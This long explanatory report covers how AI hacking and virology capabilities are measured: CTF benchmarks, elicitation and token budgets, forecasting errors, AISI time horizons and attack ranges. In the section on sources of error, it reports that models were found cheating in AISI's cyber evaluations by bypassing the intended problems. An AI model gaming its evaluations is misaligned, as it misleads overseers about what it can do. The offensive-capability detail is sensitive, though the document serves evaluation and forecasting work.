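Both results can be true because they come from different tasks. A PrimeVul model has to judge a single function by reading it, while the systems in the final could read the whole project, run it, and try again until something crashed. The second task would have done better on the 2018 checklist, because the program itself serves as a perfect simulator and a crash is an immediate signal of success. Someone who applied the checklist to "finding vulnerabilities" in general in 2020 could have missed this difference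 if they hadn't asked what the machine would be allowed to do.

The two mistakes push a forecast in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. A forecaster who believed the BigVul scores and predicted in 2020 that machines would find most planted flaws by 2025 would have been right about DARPA's final, but for reasons almost unrelated to how it happened. A correct forecast of this kind is poor evidence that the same forecasting method will work on the next task.

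## Hacking-competition benchmarks: testing effort and a missed forecast

In DARPA's competition, a crash quickly proved there was a flaw, but human reviewers often had to decide whether a patch was right. Capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions avoid that judgment. The organisers hide a secret string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or an encrypted file, and contestants have to break the protection to get it. A computer can score an attempt by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag.

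Past competitions also supply benchmark builders with ready-made tasks, known answers and records of how long people took. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover fields such as cryptography, web security and forensics, and the first human team to solve each one took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours. In guided mode, a model answers a series of smaller questions that lead towards the flag. The unguided score is the percentage of tasks in which the model finds the flag without that help, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points.

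The best of the eight models in the 2024 paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven tasks unguided, a score of 17.5%. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. But each model had only one attempt per task, could take at most 15 actions, and could look back at only the last three. The same models might have scored higher under looser limits.

### Testing the same model again

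CTF tasks provide some of the clearest measurements of how much elicitation can raise a score. InterCode-CTF is an easier benchmark, with 100 tasks from a practice site for high-school students. Its builders reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40% of them. Google DeepMind later reported 29% for Gemini 1.0, and a third team reached 72% with specially built interactive tools. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then re-tested the benchmark, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 95%.

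These percentages come from different models and different sets of tasks. Palisade left out 15 tasks, mostly because they relied on internet resources that no longer existed, so its 95% means 81 of 85. If the team that reached 72% had solved none of those 15, its score on Palisade's set would have been 85%. Palisade also ran the original test software on the same 85 tasks, which allows a fairer comparison:

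| Model | Test software | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4 | Original | 1 | 40 |
| o1-preview | Original | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | Improved | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | Improved | 5 | 81 |

The improved software gave the model more standard tools and let it reason before each action, keep its full history and take up to 30 steps instead of 10. The new software and the extra attempts raised GPT-4o's result from 26 tasks to 79. Switching from GPT-4o to o1-preview in the original software added only 23 tasks. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 in the original software, so a forecaster relying on that test would have thought that OpenAI's models were getting worse.

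Part of the gain came from repeated attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-4o solved about 31% of the tasks in one attempt and 51% in ten. If it had had a 31% chance on every task, ten attempts would have brought it to 97%, but it could sometimes solve about half of the tasks and almost never the others. Extra attempts help only with tasks that are already within a model's reach, and most of the further gain had to come from the better software. Allowing multiple attempts is fair in this field. According to *InterCode* (2023), the paper behind the original software, people also rarely solve a CTF task on the first try.

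Memorised answers could have inflated the results. When Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, and they concluded that the models had probably been trained on part of the benchmark. But GPT-4o could also have used memorised flags with the original software, so memorisation can't easily explain the 53 extra tasks.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the work took about five weeks. It describes the gain as a rise from 40% to 92% with GPT-4o, but the 40% was GPT-4's score. GPT-4o's actual starting score, shown in the table, was lower, so the gain was larger.

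### Inviting outsiders to compete

Petrov and Volkov also tried opening the testing to other teams. In March 2025 Palisade held a 48-hour contest between AI agents and human teams, with 20 tasks and $7,500 in prizes. The organisers chose the tasks expecting Palisade's own 2024 agent design to solve about half of them. Four of the seven agents solved 19, and the best AI team finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams.

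Petrov and Volkov credit crowdsourcing with much of this success, but the 2024 design solved 14 tasks instead of the expected ten. About four of the nine unexpected successes therefore did not depend on the outside teams. One of the four agents that solved 19 tasks was Palisade's own, a standard copy of Claude Code with a prompt for CTF tasks. Another came from a participant who had worked on its design for 17 hours, and a third from a team that had worked for about 500. The contest was too easy to show how much the additional hours had helped.

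A harder contest a week later had 62 tasks. The agent with 500 hours of work behind it solved 20, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two thirds of the tasks required an agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. Anyone who saw only Palisade's results would have concluded that AI agents could solve 8% of the tasks instead of 32%. Neither contest required teams to use the same model, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from the agents' design.

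### What a larger computing budget buys

Testers also limit how long a model may work, usually by capping its tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes. A higher limit lets the model explore further, correct mistakes or start again. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) argues that this is especially useful in hacking because success is usually obvious, so an agent can keep trying until something works.

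AISI ran the largest published tests of this effect on CTF tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) covers 71 tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and was told when it had found the flag. All ten models were still improving at the token limit, by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. Newer models solved harder tasks and were more reliable on the tasks they could solve.

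In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points:

score ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points on average. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. The average run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10, and none cost more than $60. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

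Small budgets are common because a benchmark needs many runs. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr recalls a similar surprise at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. Its staff expected scores on a set of machine-learning problems to level off as they collected more attempts, but the scores kept rising.

A larger budget doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model barely improved on Cybench when given a substantially larger budget. The tasks may have been too hard for it. AISI says that until late 2025 many models got stuck early, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost.

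The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the kind of task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured how models would score under different spending limits. On Cybench, the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per task and 86.4% with $2.10. On a defensive benchmark, in which models investigate past attacks through security logs, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. If that holds widely, larger budgets will help attackers more than defenders on some tasks, but results from one model on two benchmarks are weak evidence for this.

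### Dividing a gain between model and tester

Comparing a new model's score with an old one's often means comparing two test set-ups as well. Here is an invented example:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 25% |
| New model | 40% | 70% |

If testers gave the old model the small budget and the new one the large budget, the published score would rise by 50 points, from 20% to 70%. Someone who changed the model first would credit it with 20 of those points (from 20% to 40%), while someone who raised the budget first would credit the model with 45 (from 25% to 70%). Both calculations are correct, because the new model makes better use of the larger budget and part of the gain needs both changes. In the AISI results, newer models also gain more from extra tokens. A single figure for the model's share of the gain is therefore meaningful only with a stated budget,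 as is a time horizon.

The best score on Cybench rose from 17.5% in 2024 to 94.1% in 2026, which Kassianik and colleagues measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their set-up allowed up to three submissions and $2.10 of computing per run, without the 2024 limit of 15 actions. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per task at the $2.10 limit. The larger of the two budgets raised that model's score by about ten points.

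Better models probably still account for most of the 77-point rise. In 2024, Zhang, Perry and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with four versions of their software and three attempts per task, and its score stayed between 15% and 20%. Running the 2024 models under the 2026 conditions would settle the question, but nobody appears to have done so. AISI says that in its own tests it cannot precisely separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

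Such gaps can matter when deciding whether to release a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders using better software have reportedly found greater cyber capabilities than were measured before release.

### The forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe the survey, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

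| Benchmark | Task | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Professional CTF tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

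The median forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low, equivalent to eight of the 40 tasks. Still, 70% of the 130 people who gave a valid 80% range included the result in it. A well-calibrated group would have done so about 80% of the time, so these forecasters were only somewhat overconfident.

The starting figure explains part of the error. The survey listed 35% as the best score so far, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecaster expected a rise of 27 points. Adding the same rise to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. This assumes that forecasters reasoned from the starting score, but some may have guessed the final score directly.

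The forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed in the opposite direction and was seven points too high. AI companies compete more openly on this benchmark than on most others, and Epoch AI notes that some of their staff work on raising the score. The forecasters cited this effort as a reason to expect fast progress. They also thought that coding suited the new reasoning models, and that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores begin to climb.

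Forecasters therefore expected much faster progress on the benchmark that companies were openly trying to improve. The difference is clearest in the share of remaining failures that they expected models to eliminate:

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 58% |
| Cybench | 42% | 72% |

With the corrected starting score of 45%, the result for Cybench would be 67%, still higher than for SWE-bench Verified. Open competition between companies was a poor predictor of which score would improve more. Competition may still have raised the SWE-bench score, since nobody knows how far that score would have risen without it.

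A second forecast, for SWE-bench Verified, was wrong in a similar way. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a best score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Eli Lifland worked on both the scenario and the survey, so the second error is not independent confirmation.

The 88% forecast was also more demanding than it looked. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one of the models it had run. To reach the forecast, a single model would have had to solve about as many problems as all of those models combined.

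### Did companies hide their hacking scores?

Of the few dozen forecasters who explained their Cybench answers, some described the tasks as hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. The tasks were hard, but model scores had already risen from 17.5% to at least 35% within months of the benchmark's release.

Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because a model that did well would look dangerous and the company might face more scrutiny. This is a sensible reason to expect low published scores, but not to expect less capable models.

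Events in 2025 mostly went against this theory. A score of 82% was public by the end of the year. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of playing down such abilities. Cybench is public, so outsiders can run it on any model they can access, as the US AI Safety Institute did with o1.

Some evidence from early in the year supported the theory. By May 2025 nobody had published a Cybench score for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had instead reported results on its own private CTF tasks, where o3 scored 58% and another of its systems scored 70%. It had also reported 23% for o1 on the same tasks, so the improvement was public, but forecasters who followed only Cybench would have missed it.

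### What five benchmarks cannot show

The survey is a weak test of whether forecasters generally underestimate neglected tasks. Its only security benchmark, Cybench, was hardly neglected. All five benchmarks are scored automatically, so the survey provides no evidence about tasks that are hard to check. The five results are also not independent, because progress in general-purpose models tends to raise scores on several benchmarks at once.

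The forecasts may have been accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the model raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined the two groups.

The participants were also an unusual sample. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Security specialists might have made different mistakes.

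### The 2026 survey and the state of Cybench

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new edition of the survey, with questions on subjects including benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. The questions run to the end of the year, so there is no overall result yet. One is about the highest score on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a prediction market on the same question, will use Epoch AI's latest official scores even if the institute changes its method, so whether a forecast turns out right could depend partly on a revision to the index.

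The only early evidence comes from individuals. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions from mid-January and says the one about time horizons for software tasks already looked clearly too low by early March. One person's early review can't show how accurate the survey's median forecast will be.

Cybench is now close to saturated, and refusals have become a larger problem than difficulty for some models. Kassianik and colleagues ran 39 of the tasks three times, which makes 117 runs per model. Their success and refusal rates correspond to these counts, all with a limit of $2.10:

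| Model | Solved | Failed with a refusal | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 solved every task that it did not refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4%, but all of its failures were also refusals. The drop probably came only from OpenAI tightening its safeguards, but on a plot of scores by release date it would look like a collapse in hacking ability. Kassianik and colleagues identified refusals partly by searching for typical phrases, so a few of the refusals they counted may have been ordinary failures in which the model apologised and gave up.

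Some forecasters expected companies to keep hacking scores down by not publishing results. Refusals can now also lower the scores that are published, but they don't limit every attacker equally. DeepSeek v4 Flash, for example, refused none of the tasks and solved 86.4% of them.

The high scores may also include some memorised answers. Zhang, Perry and colleagues chose recent tasks to reduce this risk, but by July 2026 every task was at least two years old, and the competition organisers had published detailed solutions. The defensive benchmark is even older, and Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could answer a substantial share of its questions without looking at the evidence.

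## The length of cyber tasks that AI can complete

Scores on Cybench have little room left to rise, but a time horizon can keep growing as models complete longer tasks. AISI tracks the horizon for cyber tasks, at success rates of 50% or 80%, to help governments prepare for more capable models.

### How to calculate a time horizon

The method comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 170 tasks in software and AI research that take people between one second and 30 hours.

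The researchers first had skilled people attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary mean. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the results:

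p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. The other two values, h and β, are chosen to match the model's results as closely as possible. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

A task of length h gives p = 1 ÷ 2, so h is the 50% time horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 would have these chances:

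| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β). In METR's data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8 to 1. An attacker who can easily retry may find even a 20% chance of success useful, so a model can be dangerous on tasks longer than either horizon.

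The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. If the best horizon was 30 minutes one January and two hours the next, it doubled twice in 12 months, so the doubling time was six months.

METR's 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

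Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models, so selecting easier ones raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

### Two estimates, then two models above both

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. Its internal estimate in February 2026 was 4.7 months, which it published that May in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The difference is easier to see as growth per year:

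annual growth factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

If the horizon doubles every eight months, it becomes 2.8 times as long each year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it becomes 5.9 times as long. After two years, it would be 8 times its starting length by the first estimate and 34 times by the second.

Some of this difference may come from the choice of period. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used the eight-month figure and called it an upper bound, described task length growing from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's doubling time also shortens with a later start, from 207 days for the whole period to 143 days (4.7 months) for models from 2024 onward.

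Starting the trend line later captures a recent acceleration but leaves fewer models to fit. When AISI refitted the trend leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the faster trend. The test can't show whether that trend will last.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. From there, the eight-month trend would give about 28 minutes by April 2026, and the 4.7-month trend about 40. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, each at least eight hours long, on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

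### Running out of long tasks

These results also reached the limit of what the method can measure, because the longest task in AISI's suite is 12 hours. To find an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the success rate to fall to 80%. Without them, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

Suppose a model succeeds on 98% of its attempts at 12-hour tasks. The formula then gives an 80% horizon of 147 hours if β is 1, and 42 hours if β is 2. Both curves give a 98% success rate at 12 hours, and only results on longer tasks could show which is more accurate.

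AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which is low for recent models, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The published figure therefore describes what a model can do with a low token limit and simple software, and AISI says it understates the models' abilities.

Long tasks take a lot of expert time to add. Timing five experts on one 12-hour task takes about 60 hours of work, and more if some of them fail. AISI has only a few human completion times for its six longest tasks. As of 26 October 2026, its blog listed no newer time-horizon estimate.

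### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. The model has to complete a whole chain of steps without human help. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

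Seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 took part in the first study, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The first complete attacks came later:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

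Ten attempts per model are too few for a precise comparison. If two equally good models completed nine of 20 attempts between them, the split would be at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed that range before.

Completion counts also hide partial progress. The first version of Mythos Preview finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In a long chain, a small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the number of completed attacks. If every step had the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the rate of completing the whole chain, from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so this is only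 an illustration.

The two ranges were also easier to attack than well-defended networks. AISI notes that they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges, and its designers didn't deliberately include a way in. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, the institute tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off:

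| Model | Completed the attack | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempts | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the run counts, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the median times and costs. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The running times measure how long the models took, so they are not time horizons, which measure how long the work takes people.

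AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (cursdeguvernare.ro) reports that cyber progress in 2026 outpaced AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them during the year. AISI ran the tests itself and often had access to models before release, so a lack of information about recent scores can't easily explain the error. Such surprises are more likely because tests take a long time to build. A range like Zero Energy takes five months, and at one doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon more than doubles in that time.

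The result has important limits. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The test therefore shows what the models can do from inside a network but provides little evidence about whether they could get in. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching or responding. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

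Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better software, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved them.

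### Which tasks get into the measurement

The ranges test long attacks, but AISI leaves them out of its horizon calculation because it had only two in May 2026. It calculates the horizon entirely from its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. These tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's testing, explains that AISI invested early in automated tests because it often has only a short time with a model before release. Tasks that a computer can score quickly suit that schedule. If Wei's argument about verifiability is right, AI also learns such tasks fastest, so the horizon may be longer than it would be on a representative sample of attack work.

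Cheating is another possible source of error. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If testers count a run as a success even though the model bypassed the intended problem, they will overestimate the model's time horizon.

The task lengths are also uncertain. Experts have timed just over a third of AISI's tasks and estimated the length of the rest. METR had human times for 148 of 169 tasks, or 88%. If every task length were twice its true value, every horizon would be too, but the trend would stay the same. An error that affects short tasks more than long ones would change the trend.

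METR found an apparent example when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The time horizon on those problems doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that SWE-bench's annotators underestimated how long its easiest problems would take METR's contractors.

For example, if two models released a year apart have true horizons of 20 and 80 minutes, the horizon has doubled twice and the doubling time is six months. If the 20-minute tasks are mislabelled as five-minute tasks but the 80-minute tasks are labelled correctly, the horizon appears to rise from five minutes to 80. That is four doublings, so the measured doubling time is three months. AISI's estimates could contain the same error or the opposite one, and timing more of the short tasks would help rule out both.

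Familiarity with a task also affects how long it takes. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A problem that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. Similarly, a model with a two-hour cyber horizon might save much less time for an attacker who already knows the target well.

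### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR tried to measure whether its tasks were unrealistically tidy. Its researchers listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to make real work harder for AI, such as a limited resource, a novel situation or an environment that changes during the task. They then counted how many of these factors were present in each of the longer tasks.

Models did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy group, performance improved at a similar pace in both, with no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

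A forecaster could take this as evidence against selection bias. If messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth, progress on messy work will follow the same trend after a delay. If the horizon were ten times shorter, for example, the delay would be 3.3 doublings, or about 16 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

Critics of the method reply that METR's tasks were not messy enough to support that conclusion. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8, whereas METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR therefore compared tidy tasks with slightly less tidy ones. All the tasks were also scored automatically, so even the messiest had a success criterion that someone could specify in advance.

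The size of the effect adds to this concern. If success kept falling by 8 points per factor, a task with a score of 12 would have a success rate about 70 points lower than an average task of the same length. The decline probably doesn't stay linear that far, since success can't fall below zero, but METR had no tasks it could use to measure the actual drop.

METR answers that it checked the trend in several ways besides testing for messiness. The trend for 2023 to 2025 without the shortest tasks agreed with the trend since 2019. SWE-bench Verified also showed exponential growth, and the problems from METR's own code were real work that no model could have seen in training. These checks make it less likely that the trend is an accident of one set of tasks, but they don't settle the critics' point, because all of them used software problems with a clear test of success. Kwa and colleagues accept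 much of this, saying that the results can't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job, and that accurate forecasts may require more realistic benchmarks.

METR's tasks mostly lack several difficulties that attackers may face, such as defenders who respond, systems that change during the attack and mistakes that they can't undo. AISI's suite has no published messiness scores, so it is unclear whether its tasks are closer to real work than METR's.

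### Cyber compared with other domains

Comparing doubling times across domains is another way to test whether a trend depends on the choice of tasks:

| Tasks | Models or period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 2019–2025 | 50% | 6.8 months |
| METR's software tasks | 2024 | 50% | 4.7 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Late 2023–2024 | 50% | About 2.3 months |
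| AISI's cyber tasks | November 2025 estimate | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI's cyber tasks | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | From late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 80% | 4.2 months |

Including Mythos Preview shortens the last figure to 4.0 months. Cyber and software horizons therefore grew at similar rates over roughly the same period. METR also studied other fields in 2025, and according to AISI's trends report, horizons in mathematics, competitive programming and visual computer use lengthened at similar but not identical rates. The horizons themselves can differ by a large factor between domains, so a two-hour horizon for software does not imply a two-hour horizon for anything else.

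We would expect similar growth in cyber and software if general AI improvements spill over into cyber. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming.

However, these domains are poor tests of progress on neglected tasks. AI companies compete intensely on programming, and much of hacking is reading and writing code. Mathematics and competitive programming also have answers that a computer can check. The rates could be similar because AI ability is rising generally, or because researchers have mostly measured time horizons in domains where training works well. Measuring a domain where scoring is slow, disputed or expensive would help separate these explanations, but time horizons are hardest to calculate in such domains.

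### Flaws in real software

Some recent tests have used real software instead of prepared targets. Booz Allen, a consultancy, tested nine leading models on a planted flaw and a genuine one they could not have seen before, both in a large software library. The models scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw, but all nine scored zero on the genuine one, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. One genuine flaw is very weak evidence, and the systems in DARPA's final did find real vulnerabilities.

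Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* offers a broader comparison. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, tests them on real software and hardware and sorts the challenges into four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model did at least twice as well on the first three levels, so the rapid progress extended to real targets. But GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The time-horizon method assumes that success falls steadily as tasks take people longer. Difficulty ratings are not the same as completion times, and chance may explain part of the pattern. Still, if human times predict success on real targets as poorly as these ratings do, a horizon measured on prepared tasks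 will be a weak guide to which real systems a model can break into.

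## Biology: written tests and laboratory trials

Hacking benchmarks and real attacks both take place on a computer. Biology benchmarks are usually written tests, but the real task takes place in a laboratory, where someone has to keep cells alive and handle tiny volumes of liquid. A language model cannot physically do this work, so much of the risk depends on how much it helps the person who does. Researchers call this help uplift, the difference between what people achieve with a model and what similar people achieve without one.

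### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came out in 2025. eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns* attributes it to SecureBio (a non-profit that designs biosecurity tests), the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the 322 questions, which cover practical laboratory work, especially finding out why an experiment failed. According to SecureBio, the test leaves out openly hazardous material and general molecular biology methods.

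Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of four to ten statements per question for tests of this type. All-or-nothing marking keeps scores low. Someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a six-statement question fully right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), if the judgments were independent. At 90% per statement, the score would be 53%, so halving the errors on single statements can double the score.

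About three dozen experts each took the part of the test that matched their speciality. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except language models and colleagues. These are some of the scores:

| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, average | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, tested before release in April 2026 | 52.0% |

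OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts on questions from their own fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.5 beat all of them, so the comparison with experts can't show any further progress, though scores can still rise. GPT-5.5 scored only eight points higher than o3, making about 15% fewer errors. All these models are general-purpose, so much of the gain probably comes from general improvements, though companies may also have trained them on biology.

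Published scores don't always agree. In May 2026 Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gave scores of 55 to 61% for the latest models, although SecureBio had described 52.0% as higher than the score of any other model it had tested. Different sets of questions may explain the gap. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only questions without images, which leaves 107 of the 279 it gives as the full test's total. A score on those 107 isn't comparable with one on all 322.

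### Experts expected this after 2030

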